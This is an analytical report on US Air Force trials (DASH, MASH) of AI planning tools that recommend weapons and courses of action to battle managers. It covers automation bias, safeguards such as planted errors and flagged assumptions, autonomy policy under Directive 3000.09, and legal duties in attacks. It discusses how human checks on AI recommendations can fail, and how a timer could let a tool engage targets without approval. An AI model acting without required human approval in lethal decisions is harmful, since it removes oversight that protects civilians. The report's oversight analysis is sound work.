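In DASH 2, battle managers received a ranked list of effectors, often with reasons, and chose from it. Battle managers seem to have done more rewriting in DASH 3. Nguyen told Henley that the AI's drafts were a starting point.

Editing a draft is harder to do well than choosing from a list because the editor has to notice what is missing. In the ship case, anyone can compare a tug arriving at 16:00 with a repair team arriving at 13:00, but it takes more thought to notice that a tidy draft sends the helicopter home after it drops off the specialists, leaving the crew with no way off the ship.

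The Air Force has not published how often operators rejected the first option, changed a draft or threw out the whole list. These counts would be easy to collect, but they would mean little without data on whether the first option was valid. If a crew accepts the first option 98 times in 100, the tool may be excellent or the crew may have stopped checking.

Two people may also share the decision. A battle manager who lacks the authority to order a plan passes options to a general, who sees only those the battle manager kept. The general may assume that the battle manager checked the fuel, while the battle manager expects the general's staff to do it. Unless the unit has agreed who verifies what, both may approve a plan whose fuel requirements nobody has checked.

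Zall told DefenseScoop that in the finished system, crews would use their normal tools while the AI services worked "behind the glass, mostly transparent to them," by which he seems to have meant invisible. This would keep the screen simple, but a battle manager who cannot tell which entries came from the AI cannot give them extra scrutiny.

### What officials want from the person

Claude gave reporters two reasons for keeping a person in the process. The first is that some machine plans do not work, so someone has to check them "for the foreseeable future." He expects developers to add the missing factors over time, which would weaken this reason. The second, he told The War Zone, is that even with a great deal of automation there will have to be "a human to decide this is the right thing to do." This reason would hold even if the software's plans were always viable.

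Zall hopes software will do most of the computation and give people more time for moral decisions and creative solutions. Capt. Dennis Williams, a Canadian operator in DASH 3, told Henley that the tools could free up time for "the human aspects of warfare."

The little evidence available suggests that crews will spend the time they save on more taskings. At MASH, Sochia's team apparently used the time saved on one tasking to complete four or five more, which leaves roughly ten minutes for each. After DASH 2, according to The War Zone, Ohlund was enthusiastic about running several kill chains (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) at once. There are good military reasons for doing so, but it means less human attention per attack. For Zall's hope to come true, a commander would have to reserve the time. If software cuts a 16-minute job to three minutes, the crew could spend another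 five deciding whether to attack at all and still finish in half the original time.

Zall also expects the software's options to offset human biases. A full list could correct Mucheberger's habit of thinking first of the RC-135, for example. The list would not help if developers had trained the tool on the choices of past crews who shared that habit.

Cropsey would rather limit what the software does, so that operators can sense when an answer is wrong. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that there is "a sweet point" between the complexity of the task, people's ability to connect the inputs with the outputs, and their trust in the model.

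His advice is in tension with Zall's. Software helps most when it proposes something the operator would not have considered, but the operator is also least able to judge those proposals. Mucheberger might welcome a satellite on the list without having the training to judge whether it suits the job. A unit could address this by sending unfamiliar options to a specialist, such as a Guardian for the satellite, and letting the battle manager decide the rest. The specialist would have to be on shift, and waiting for an answer would use up some of the time the software saved.

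### Directive 3000.09 and tools that only recommend

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. The latest public version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced one from 2012. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not use the phrase "human in the loop."

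The directive also does not define "appropriate levels." Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the circumstances. That is a fair reason not to prescribe one procedure for every weapon, but the vagueness also makes it hard to show that any particular procedure falls short.

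The directive may soon change. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on September 3. No replacement seems to have been published by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it.

The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI rather than repeating the phrase about human judgment. It defines "controllable" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it as needed. A person could meet that definition by watching the software and stepping in when something goes wrong, which is usually called "human on the loop" and is less strict than requiring approval in advance.

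It is uncertain whether the directive covers the DASH tools. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems," which could exempt software that ranks missiles but does not fire them. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that use autonomy to cue potential targets to operators or to prioritize selected targets, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The DASH functions "perceive actionable entity" and "match effectors" are close to those tasks. Much may depend on whether the Air Force treats the software as part of a weapon system or as a staff tool. Just Security also finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fall.

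The answer determines which requirements apply:

| Status of the software | What the 2023 directive requires |
|---|---|
| Not part of a weapon system | Nothing |
| Part of a semi-autonomous weapon system | Realistic testing, an understandable interface and trained operators, but no special senior review |
| Part of an autonomous weapon system | The same, plus approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding, with some exceptions |

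The requirements in the middle row would make a real difference to the DASH tools. The Department of Defense requires tests against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, but no public account of the 2025 trials describes such tests. The department also wants "transparent" technology and data sources, meaning that the relevant personnel can audit and explain them, which is nearly the opposite of what Zall means by the word.

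A small change could move a tool from the middle row to the last one. If the software can send orders directly to a weapon, a programmer could add a timer that sends the top-ranked option unless somebody objects within 30 seconds. The system could then select and engage a target without further input, which would make it autonomous under the directive even though the screen looks the same and an operator can still stop it. A buyer should therefore ask whether the software is technically unable to act without approval or only a setting prevents it.

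Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies want the Pentagon to settle the matter by extending the directive to software. In *Defining Autonomy*, they argue that officials still read the policy as being about drones and munitions, although the software that directs those weapons may soon make the lethal decision. Their proposed definition of an autonomous weapon covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would still exclude a tool that only recommends. Yet they also write that the directive's scope would include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill," which could cover every DASH tool and a good deal of ordinary staff software. The narrower wording seems more workable, but it does not address careless approval.

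Congress may also put the phrase about human judgment into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill in June that would do so. The draft would also require records of target selection data and logic, and a central file of failures and near misses. Such a file would be valuable for planning tools if it included bad recommendations that an operator caught, because these leave no trace on the battlefield. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was still uncertain whether the Senate language would become law.

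### Legal duties of the person who approves an attack

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack no matter how the staff planned it. A commander may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military law manual also requires feasible precautions.

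None of these duties transfers to a program. The Department of Defense also requires people who authorize, direct or operate weapon systems with autonomous functions to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The approving officer therefore needs more than a ranking by speed and chance of success. They have to know how the crew identified the target, who else is nearby and whether another weapon would work with less harm to civilians. The DASH 3 tools accounted for risk, which might include risk to civilians, and the limits in a BattleEffect include rules of engagement. However, the published accounts do not mention an estimate of civilian harm. Unless the evaluators included the law in their scoring, they could rate a plan viable and tactically valid even if it was unlawful.

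Faster planning could raise the legal standard in practice, because what is "feasible" depends partly on the time available. If software gives a crew ten extra minutes before an attack, a second look at the target may become feasible. A commander who uses all ten minutes to plan another attack might have trouble arguing that there was no time to verify the first target, although urgent threats elsewhere would be a good defense.

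In a coalition crew, an allied operator who reviews an American tool's plan may be working to a different national policy from an American colleague. The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, lists three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners. An article there offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

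### Three hundred options and fifty minutes

Two DASH 2 tools produced too many options for a full review. In one hour, they generated around 300 options for each of about 20 problems. Reading each option for ten seconds would take 50 minutes per problem, or almost 17 hours in total.

If 70 percent of the 300 options are valid, 90 are faulty. At 90 percent validity, 30 are faulty, and at 97 percent, nine are. These percentages come from different tools and trials, so they serve only as a range. Operators will read only the top of the list, so the share of valid options among the first few matters most. The Air Force has not published that figure.

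A good ranking would put the faulty options at the bottom. If the ranking does nothing to separate good options from bad, and faults occur independently, the first three would look like this:

| Share of valid options | Chance of at least one faulty option in the top three | Chance that all three are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 97% | 9% | Under 0.01% |

The last column is too optimistic for real software. A tool that ignores cloud cover might rank three infrared weapons highest, and all three would fail together.

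An operator can read an option in ten seconds but can rarely check one that quickly. With 20 problems an hour, a lone operator has three minutes for each. If checking an option's fuel, timing and target takes two minutes, the operator can properly check only one option and has a minute left to choose.

Checking is not always an improvement, because reviewers also reject good plans. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of faulty plans but wrongly rejects 5 percent of valid ones, and replaces every rejected plan with their own. In DASH 3, 48 percent of the human plans were valid. If that holds for the replacements, 100 plans would come out as follows:

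| Valid plans from the tool | Valid plans after the review |
|---|---|
| 70 | About 80 |
| 90 | About 92 |
| 97 | About 96 |

With the 97 percent tool, the reviewer throws out about five good plans in every 100 to catch two or three bad ones, then replaces them all with plans that fail half the time, so the number of valid plans falls slightly. There is still reason for a person to check such a tool, because the few faults a reviewer catches may be the ones that would have killed someone, and a count of valid plans gives them no extra weight. The result suggests that the reviewer should repair a rejected plan or move to the next option on the list, instead of starting again alone. If the next option were valid 97 percent of the time and did not share the fault, the number of valid plans would rise to about 99.

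The 80 percent catch rate is the most doubtful figure in this example because it depends on a busy operator continuing to look for faults after dozens of good recommendations.

### Accepting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to miss a problem because the software did not flag it, or to follow a recommendation despite having enough information to reject it.

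*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a simulated flight task in which some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. These participants missed events that the computer failed to announce, and they did worse on the monitoring task than participants without it. Those with the computer also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always right.

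A machine's first draft can also anchor people, so that they do not move far enough away from it. The study closest to the DASH situation is *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), in which 30 airline pilots replanned flights with different versions of a planning aid. With some versions the pilots worked out routes themselves, while another suggested a complete route. When that suggestion was poor, pilots who received it were more inclined to accept it, despite their professional experience, than those who had begun with their own ideas.

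Knowledge of AI also seems to affect how much people trust its advice, but the relationship is not linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge, then leveled off among those with the most.

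If that pattern holds for battle managers, two weeks with a new tool could be a risky amount of experience, enough to overcome their initial distrust but not to learn where the tool fails. This is an extrapolation, because the participants were members of the public, while battle managers have years of training in the task itself. The two older experiments also used far simpler software than a current language model. Together, these findings are a good reason to measure automation bias in the next DASH trial, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it would occur in these crews.

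Some operators trust AI too little. The War Zone mentions a DARPA test from several years ago in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant in a fighter cockpit before it could help, because he was convinced it would endanger him. Rejecting a tool that is better than its operator can lead to deaths, as can blindly accepting a bad one.

### Whether trust followed accuracy

Nguyen told Henley that she started DASH 3 doubting whether technology belonged in such difficult and nuanced decisions, but came to see the tools as user-friendly and timesaving. Henley reports that other operators also gained trust in the tools as they used them and saw how quickly the AI could generate viable solutions.

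Most of these reasons concern convenience and speed. They are good reasons to want a tool, but a quick, easy-to-use tool can still fail to account for the weather.

Nguyen's remark about "80% solutions" is more informative. She knew the drafts were incomplete and valued them as a foundation, which sounds like sensible trust. But it matters which 20 percent is missing. An operator can fill in missing radio frequencies within a minute, but a draft that leaves out the way off the ship may do more harm than no draft at all, because its neat timetable makes it look as if somebody has already thought about the crew.

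The operators' growing trust may have been justified, since the developers kept working on the software during the trial. But the operators had helped to shape the tools and may have liked them partly for that reason. Nobody outside the Air Force can tell how much each factor contributed, because neither trust ratings nor scores for each tool are public.

The seven tools in DASH 3 offered a good way to test whether operators' trust followed accuracy. It did if they trusted the most accurate tool most and the least accurate tool least, but not if they trusted all seven about equally or preferred the one with the nicest screen. Evaluators could also ask operators to estimate the chance that each plan they choose will work, which takes a few seconds per decision. If those estimates are accurate, about 80 percent of the plans that operators call 80 percent likely to work should turn out to be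 valid.

Ohlund describes "continuing to build trust with operators" as part of the way forward. That is reasonable if the tool deserves trust, but in a trial meant to raise trust, an operator who is skeptical because of a real fault will count as a problem. A better aim would be for operators' trust to match the quality of the tool.

### Comparing the safeguards

Officials have not described testing any specific safeguard against automation bias in the DASH series. The table compares six safeguards that a unit could adopt.

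| Safeguard | Main cost | Reason to expect an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Show fewer options | The best one may be hidden | Three options take 30 seconds to read, 300 take 50 minutes |
| State the reasons | Slower answers and more to read | Weak, since people may accept a persuasive wrong reason |
| Flag the assumptions | Developers must know what they assumed | Directs attention to missing factors |
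| Plant errors | Staff must keep them out of real orders | Measures how many faults the crew catches |
| Make a human plan first | Minutes for each decision | Experiments show less acceptance of wrong advice |
| Practice without the tool | Training hours | Preserves the knowledge needed to check it |

Showing fewer options is the easiest change and probably the first to try. The three options on the screen should be different kinds of response, such as a tug, a repair team and an evacuation. Three departure times for the same tug would leave the operator little to decide. The full list can stay one click away.

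In the Brazilian test of an offline language model, stated reasons nearly tripled the answering time without improving the score. A reason helps if it contains a fact that the operator can check, such as the tug's arrival time, but a general one like "best overall fit for the mission" only adds words.

A flagged assumption takes less effort to read. "Assumes clear sky over the target" takes two seconds and would have exposed the infrared error that Claude described. Flagging works only for assumptions the developers know about, and operators will learn to ignore the warnings if a screen shows 15 of them. The software should show the one or two assumptions that would change the ranking if they were wrong.

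Some checks do not need a person. Ryan Tseng, president of the defense company Shield AI, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that designers should keep language models separate from an aircraft's critical systems to limit the damage the models can do. A planning tool could follow the same principle by having a separate, simpler program check every draft for fuel, timing and closed airfields before anyone sees it. The operator could then spend the three minutes on questions that the tabulated data doesn't cover.

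Making people think before they see the advice has the best experimental support of the six. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of doing this with 199 participants, including making them decide first and making them wait for the AI's suggestion. These methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

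That last result should worry anyone who redesigns software around operators' comments, as the DASH teams did. If an early version had required crews to commit to a choice before seeing the ranking, the teams might well have removed that step by the second week.

However, a complete human plan took around 19 minutes in DASH 3, so writing one first would cancel the benefit of the software. A one-minute sketch might be enough. For the drifting ship, the battle manager would write "tug, with a way off for the crew" before opening the list, and would then notice at once if a draft left the crew aboard. Even a sketch would use a third of the three minutes available for each problem, so units should probably reserve it for unfamiliar problems and for attacks that could kill civilians.

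Planted errors provide the crew's catch rate, which the review calculation lacks. Airport security services similarly insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. In an exercise, staff could alter one recommendation in 50 and count how many the crew catches. A crew that views three options for each of 20 problems an hour would see about one altered recommendation in that time. After 100 planted errors, the unit would have a fair estimate of its catch rate and could see whether the rate falls during a shift. In real operations, the method is too dangerous for anything that could lead to an attack, because a crew might miss the error and act on it.

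Practice without the tool takes the most hours, and its benefits come slowly. But operators who no longer plan by hand will eventually lose the intuition that Cropsey's safety net depends on, and new operators may never acquire it. A bipartisan provision in the Senate committee's draft would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills." Regular unaided runs would supply data for that assessment, keep the human baseline up to date, and prepare the crew to work without the list when the network goes down.

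## Combining the tools and moving them into service

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six company tools in DASH 3 was ready for planning staffs to use in operations, and that none could replace human planners by itself. He expected them to become microservices inside a larger command and control system. In the trial, each tool did one job on unclassified data while its developers were still working on it. In service, it would have to accept another program's output, run on a classified network and keep working without its developers present. The Air Force worked on connecting the tools in 2026, but has published much less about the other two requirements.

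### Three tools in a row at MASH

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 01 MASH* (2026) set the trial, a two-week sprint, for May 4 to 15 at the Howard Hughes center. The laboratory planned to notify the chosen companies by March 24, which would give them almost six weeks to prepare.

Six companies and the ShOC-N team built tools for the three functions tested in 2025, and some of the software came from those trials. In each simulation, the crew used three tools in sequence, each from a different team, according to DefenseScoop. In the ship case, the first tool would list the tow and the evacuation, the second would rank the tugs, and the third would add the specialists and the helicopter.

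Space Force Guardians worked as operators alongside the airmen, with developers sitting directly behind them. One of the Guardians, 1st Lt. Abby Warner, came from an electromagnetic warfare squadron. She told Henley that services based on the Transformational Model "adapt quickly to space ops." Her presence makes MASH harder to compare with DASH 3, where one operator had no electronic warfare experience. If the MASH crews solved electronic warfare problems better, some of the improvement may be due to people like Warner rather than the software.

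The four allied nations could see how the Americans connect their tools by watching MASH, but they could not test whether their own planning software would work in the chain.

### What the orchestrator does

The laboratory built a program it calls an orchestrator to connect the tools. Ohlund said it lets the companies' software exchange data, metadata and ontologies. Metadata is information about data, such as the source and time of a position report. An ontology is an agreed description of the kinds of things in the data and how they relate.

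It is easier to give two programs a common format than to ensure that they interpret the data in the same way. Suppose the matching tool reports "16:00" for the harbor tug, meaning the time it reaches the ship, but the planning tool treats this as the time the drift stops. Neither program produces an error message, but the line will not be attached until 16:30. The planning tool might therefore check the tow at 16:15, classify it as failed, and start the evacuation while people on deck are still handling the line. An ontology with separate entries for the two times would prevent this, but only if someone had recognized the need for both.

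The laboratory also gave operators one screen for all the tools. Elizabeth Frost, who led its part in MASH, told Henley that the screen stayed the same whichever company's software was running. This reduces training, but it can hide a change the crew needs to know about. Operators who have learned that the matching tool ignores cloud will keep watching for that fault after the Air Force installs a replacement that handles cloud well but miscalculates fuel. The screen should at least show each tool's name and version, and preferably its known weaknesses.

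The MASH trial supports the conclusion that software from rival companies could exchange data well enough for crews to complete taskings with it. Henley made a broader claim, that the trial proved integrated tools give a far better outcome than isolated ones. Proving that would require crews to use the same tools both separately and connected, on equally difficult problems, and no public account of MASH describes such a comparison.

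### Five or six taskings in the time of one

Sochia said that his team completed five or six taskings in the 50 to 60 minutes that a single tasking had taken. He then put the gain at "five or more additional taskings," which would be at least six in total. This small difference suggests that he was giving an impression rather than reading from a log.

Sochia's account is one participant's testimonial, published by the organizers' press office. DefenseScoop printed the same statement, so its article is not independent confirmation. He did not say whether the taskings were equally hard or whether anyone had checked the answers. A buyer should ask for the records of his team's runs before using the figure in a business case.

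Frost reported "a remarkable increase in the volume and quality" of the courses of action that crews submitted in the second week. She gave no numbers for either, and both the software and the crews' experience with it had changed between the two weeks.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the first trends resembled those of earlier trials, but no finished analysis seems to have appeared more than six months after MASH. For a chain of tools, the most useful results would be the share of final plans that were valid and, for each invalid plan, which tool introduced the first error.

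### The July 2026 trial

The next trial, scheduled for July 13 to 23, used the orchestrator again. In *Call 02 DASH* (2026), the Air Force Research Laboratory asked for tools that "posture and sustain assets", which roughly means helping to place forces and keep them supplied. The tasks were gap analysis, trade-off evaluation and counter-move assessment. Henley's official account does not report how well any tool performed them.

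A Guardian led the crew, which included Air Force battle managers. Schultz, by then the commander of ShOC-N, told Henley that the scenario reflected geography, logistics, and changes to the rules of engagement during a run.

Such changes are hard for connected tools to handle, because the limits enter at the first function and the later tools build on them. If the neighboring country opens its harbor to the drifting cargo ship at 13:00, the first tool has to add a tow to that harbor, the matching tool has to rank the tugs again, and the planning tool has to withdraw its old draft. If the country reverses the decision at 14:00, all three have to undo the work. A chain that sends out new information without canceling the old could leave a forbidden plan on the screen. The Air Force has not said how quickly or reliably the July tools responded to such changes.

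Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. An invented example of a problem with no perfect answer is where to base aircraft when the enemy can attack only one of two bases. The figures are the flights per day that remain possible after the attack:

| Aircraft based | Enemy attacks the near base | Enemy attacks the far base |
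|---|---|---|
| All at the near base | 10 | 60 |
| Split between the two | 30 | 40 |
| All at the far base | 35 | 5 |

No row is best in both columns. Splitting the aircraft gives the best worst case, 30 flights, but a commander confident the enemy will attack the far base would put everything at the near one. Even if software calculates all six numbers, the choice still depends on the commander's view of the enemy and willingness to take risks.

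The Air Force has published conclusions but none of the measurements that the laboratory's software showed companies and operators during the runs. One conclusion is Frost's statement that a battle manager's main mental challenges are "domain-agnostic", or the same in air and space. Edwards reports that workload data, partly from analysis by the 711th Human Performance Wing, supported her view.

That may well be right, but one crew under a Guardian's command is weak evidence. Even if airmen and Guardians find the same scenario equally tiring, that doesn't show that planning a satellite maneuver resembles planning an airstrike. Testing whether it does would take comparable problems from each domain. In the July article, a laboratory official endorses the trial's approach in almost the same words he had used in the article on MASH.

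### Capstone 2025 and the larger exercises

Promising prototypes are supposed to move on to larger events as they mature. Finney told Henley in *Capstone 2025* that the squadron integrates them into its Capstone experiments or into Bamboo Eagle, a large Air Force exercise. The 2025 Capstone took place at Nellis Air Force Base from November 17 to 21. According to DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management*, Capstones test tools close to use, while DASH explores future concepts.

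Members of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps took part, some remotely. Henley names Britain and Canada as the allied participants, and DefenseScoop adds Australia and New Zealand. DefenseScoop later called MASH the first of the squadron's experiments with active participants from another service, but that can be true only if the claim is limited to the DASH series.

Most of the AI tools named in the published accounts came from Palantir. One of them, Maverick, was meant to automate effector matching, the same job as the DASH 2 tools. It worked with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is used across the US services and in NATO, according to SIGNAL Media's *The ShOC-N Continues To Provide the Rigor*. The accounts do not mention a tool from any DASH company. A small company that did well in DASH 2 may therefore have to displace a supplier whose software the crews already have.

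The squadron used the same scenario, targets and air tasking orders for five days but made the work progressively harder by adding threats, bad weather, base closures and shortages of aircraft and weapons. Early on, operators noticed discrepancies in Maverick's targeting recommendations and changed what the tool prioritized. Capt. Stephanie Albanese, who directed the experiment, said the recommendations then became more accurate.

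This is an encouraging example, and one of the few public ones, of operators catching and correcting a planning tool's faults. But they worked on the same targets all week, so they may have adjusted Maverick to suit those targets. A sixth day with new targets would have shown whether the improvement carried over. No accuracy figures are public.

Capstone also exposed problems that a sprint on one site can avoid. The services store and send data in different formats, and Finney told DefenseScoop that part of the work was aligning the data that the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force exchanged inside Maven. The Navy took part only from within ShOC-N, so the event did not test data links to its ships. British personnel generated courses of action with their own AI tool, which they ran in parallel over a shared laboratory network. Finney praised the direct comparison between the British and American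 systems but did not say which did better.

The detailed findings on Maven are in an after-action report that Finney told SIGNAL Media was too sensitive to release. He said that improvements in tracking friendly forces and sharing missions would go into the Bamboo Eagle exercise of February 2026. That is a step toward use for Capstone's software, but not for the DASH prototypes.

### Classified networks and real data

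Lt. Col. Corey Ellsworth of the Cross-Functional Team told Henley that the framework used in July was designed to move validated tools "securely and efficiently" to classified networks. Col. Rowland Cardoni, of the acquisition office responsible for the DAF Battle Network, said his team could now "project transition opportunities." Neither officer named a tool, a network or a date.

Security approval can take months. For the July trial, companies needed only a self-assessment at the lowest level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme for contractors. That assessment covers how a company protects information on its own systems, but does not establish whether its planning tool is safe to install on a secret network. Companies also had to bring their own computers. A tool that responds in eight seconds on a company's machine may be much slower on the hardware in a secure facility.

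Slow approval also conflicts with the way developers improved the tools in the trials, where they could change the code soon after an operator complained. If each version needs three months of security review and the company finishes a new one every two weeks, crews will be using software about six versions old. The Air Force could shorten the delay by reviewing small changes separately, but someone would have to decide which changes are small, since a one-line edit to a ranking formula can alter every recommendation.

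Real performance data may not fit the software either. If the data give a different probability of defeating a target for each altitude and speed, a tool built to read the single figure in the DASH 3 spreadsheets has to average the values or reject the entry. Averaging could rank the wrong weapon first without showing an error.

Because crews know the real figures, the Air Force would also have to test people and software again on the classified data rather than rely on the 97 and 48 percent scores from DASH 3.

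### Replacing one tool in a working chain

Cropsey has promoted "disposable software," which Ohlund told DefenseScoop he took to mean replacing one version whenever a better one becomes available. The orchestrator is supposed to make that possible, and the government owns it, so no company can shut out competitors by controlling the connection. But if the orchestrator fails or garbles a message, a crew loses all three tools at once.

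Each replacement also creates new combinations to test. With three approved tools for each of three functions, there are 27 chains (3 × 3 × 3). One more matching tool adds nine chains. Running each new chain ten times in a 45-minute simulation, the length used in DASH 2, would take 67.5 hours. Evaluators could save time by first giving the new tool a fixed set of inputs with known good answers, then testing only the chains that the Air Force intends to use.

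Testers still have to try some chains of tools, because a tool that does better alone may do worse when combined with others. Suppose a planning tool needs 30 seconds for each match it receives. If the old matching tool sent it ten matches, it finished in five minutes. If a new one sent 300, as two of the DASH 2 tools could, it would take two and a half hours. Limiting the number of matches would solve this, but testers need to find the problem before crews use the tools.

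An error can also become more convincing as it moves down the chain. If a planning tool accepted the infrared weapon in Claude's cloudy-weather example, it would add appropriate refueling, jamming and an escape route, even though the weapon could not detect its target through the clouds. The operator would then see a complete plan instead of one doubtful line in a list. The planning tool should therefore check the match against the weather again, and the orchestrator should keep a record of what each tool received and sent. Evaluators can test both safeguards by inserting a known error after the first step and seeing where, if anywhere, it is caught.

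### Requirements, code and contracts

The trials are meant to help the Air Force decide what to buy. Finney told DefenseScoop that the service can turn the findings into requirements and then acquire "exactly what they want," rather than what a vendor thinks the service wants. The acquisition office would write a requirement for each microservice.

A bad requirement could preserve the weaknesses of the trials. If it specifies ten ranked options within ten seconds, a company can meet it with ten bad options. A better requirement would be that crews using the tool choose a valid option for, say, 90 percent of problems within three minutes, in scenarios the developers have not seen. Testing this would be more expensive because it requires crews and judges in addition to timing.

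The Air Force also has to settle what it may do with the code. In DASH 2, the companies kept their intellectual property rights. By July 2026, the Air Force Research Laboratory was telling companies that it "desired" unlimited rights to noncommercial software and technical data. Such rights would let the government modify the code or give it to another company to maintain, while the developer kept ownership. But the wording does not require companies to grant these rights, and it leaves out commercial products. A company that adapts a platform it already sells could offer an ordinary license instead. With awards of at most $36,000, the laboratory was also not in a strong position to demand valuable code.

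Without those rights, the Air Force can remove a tool but not repair it. If the developer raises its price or goes out of business, the Air Force needs a second approved tool for the same function. Owning the orchestrator gives the Air Force bargaining power only while that second tool exists.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published contract, requirement or fielding decision for a DASH tool. The laboratory bought research in July, and its notice ruled out buying a final software product. The Department of the Air Force's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), which covers the 2026 trials, stays open until February 2029. *DAF Issues Broad Agency Announcement on AI Application in Next-Generation C2* (Bennet, 2026) describes another research call, worth $99 million and open until August 2028. Both show continued interest in research and money for it, but neither is a decision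 to field a tool.

In *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors*, Host (2026) reports that Ohlund said in July that ABMS was entering a transition period. He described business opportunities in using AI to label the Air Force's data and in moving that data from sensors to operators. This work would help planning tools, which depend on orderly data, but it does not commit the Air Force to buying them.

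The Air Force has awarded production contracts for the software that will fly its new combat drones to a pool of six companies, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Three of the companies also received production options, which fund the first of two six-month competitive phases. The DASH companies have competed in a similar way, but for small research awards.

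A larger purchase may come in 2027. The consultancy OST Global Solutions describes a planned group of contracts for the DAF Battle Network, nicknamed "Megatron" and worth at least $4.5 billion, and expects the award between April and June. The contracts would cover supplies and services. The Air Force could perhaps use them to buy planning tools, though the published outline does not mention DASH.

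## Whether faster planning gives an advantage in combat

The case for buying planning tools rests on the theory that if one side makes more good decisions sooner, it keeps changing the situation, and its opponent has to react instead of carrying out its own plan. Maj. Gen. Claude told Brown that efforts like the Transformational Model "will determine the outcome of future conflicts," and Finney told Henley that decision advantage is "the capability gap that underwrites all others."

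Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, traces the theory to Col. John Boyd, who devised the OODA loop and concluded from air combat in the Korean War that how fast a side decides matters more than how well its weapons perform. Air University's *Decision Advantage in Competition* (2021) describes a stronger version from 2001, in which Lt. Col. Shanahan argued that acting fast enough could paralyze an opponent by leaving it unable to make sense of events. Speed may be only one factor, however. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare* lists it alongside accurate information, analysis, context and timing.

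### From faster options to an advantage

A planning tool gives an advantage only if several things happen in turn:

| What has to happen | Published evidence from the 2025 trials |
|---|---|
| The software produces options sooner | Times from DASH 2 and DASH 3 |
| The crew decides sooner | The seven-fold cut in DASH 1 |
| Forces act sooner and with better results | None |
| The gain exceeds the adversary's | None |

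Officials have not released results showing what happened after a crew sent its orders, though the simulations may have recorded this. They also have not described a simulated opponent with its own planning software.

### A 60-minute cycle

Suppose that a crew needs 60 minutes to find and strike a mobile missile launcher, and that drafting plans takes 19 of them, as it did for people in DASH 3. A tool cuts the drafting to one minute. The other times are invented:

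| Step | Without the tool | With the tool | With the tool and added checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the launcher | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Draft plans | 19 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Check the drafts | – | – | 5 min |
| Choose and send orders | 6 min | 6 min | 6 min |
| Fly to the target and strike | 25 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| **Total** | **60 min** | **42 min** | **47 min** |

Drafting becomes 19 times as fast, but the whole cycle only shortens from 60 minutes to 42, making it 1.4 times as fast. Adding five minutes of checking brings the cycle to 47 minutes and reduces the gain to just under 1.3 times. A faster tool would hardly help, because the other work would take 41 minutes even if drafting were instant.

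The gain is larger when planning takes up more of the cycle. If the crew could jam the launcher's communications from an aircraft already in place, the last step might take one minute, and faster planning would then cut the cycle from 36 minutes to 18. The daily air tasking cycle takes 72 hours, so saving 18 minutes would shorten it by less than half a percent. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks AI could shorten the 72-hour cycle, but names access to data as the main obstacle. Much of the data is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

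Even a small gain can decide whether an attack succeeds. If the launcher drives away after 45 minutes, the crew with the tool hits it, but the crew without the tool and the crew that spends five minutes checking both miss it. In the ship case, saving the same 18 minutes makes no difference because the window stays open until 17:00. The harbor tug would have its line attached at 16:49 after 19 minutes of planning, or at 16:31 after one minute.

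The table also assumes that the crew does one thing at a time, but a crew can plan its next mission while aircraft fly the current one. Nineteen minutes of drafting fit inside a 25-minute flight, so a faster tool might not make the next attack happen sooner. It would let the crew start drafting later, with newer information, which could be just as valuable as an earlier attack.

An opponent with a similar tool can save as much time. If both sides cut planning from 60 minutes to 42, neither gains a speed advantage, and both have less time to think.

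### Better plans and more problems at once

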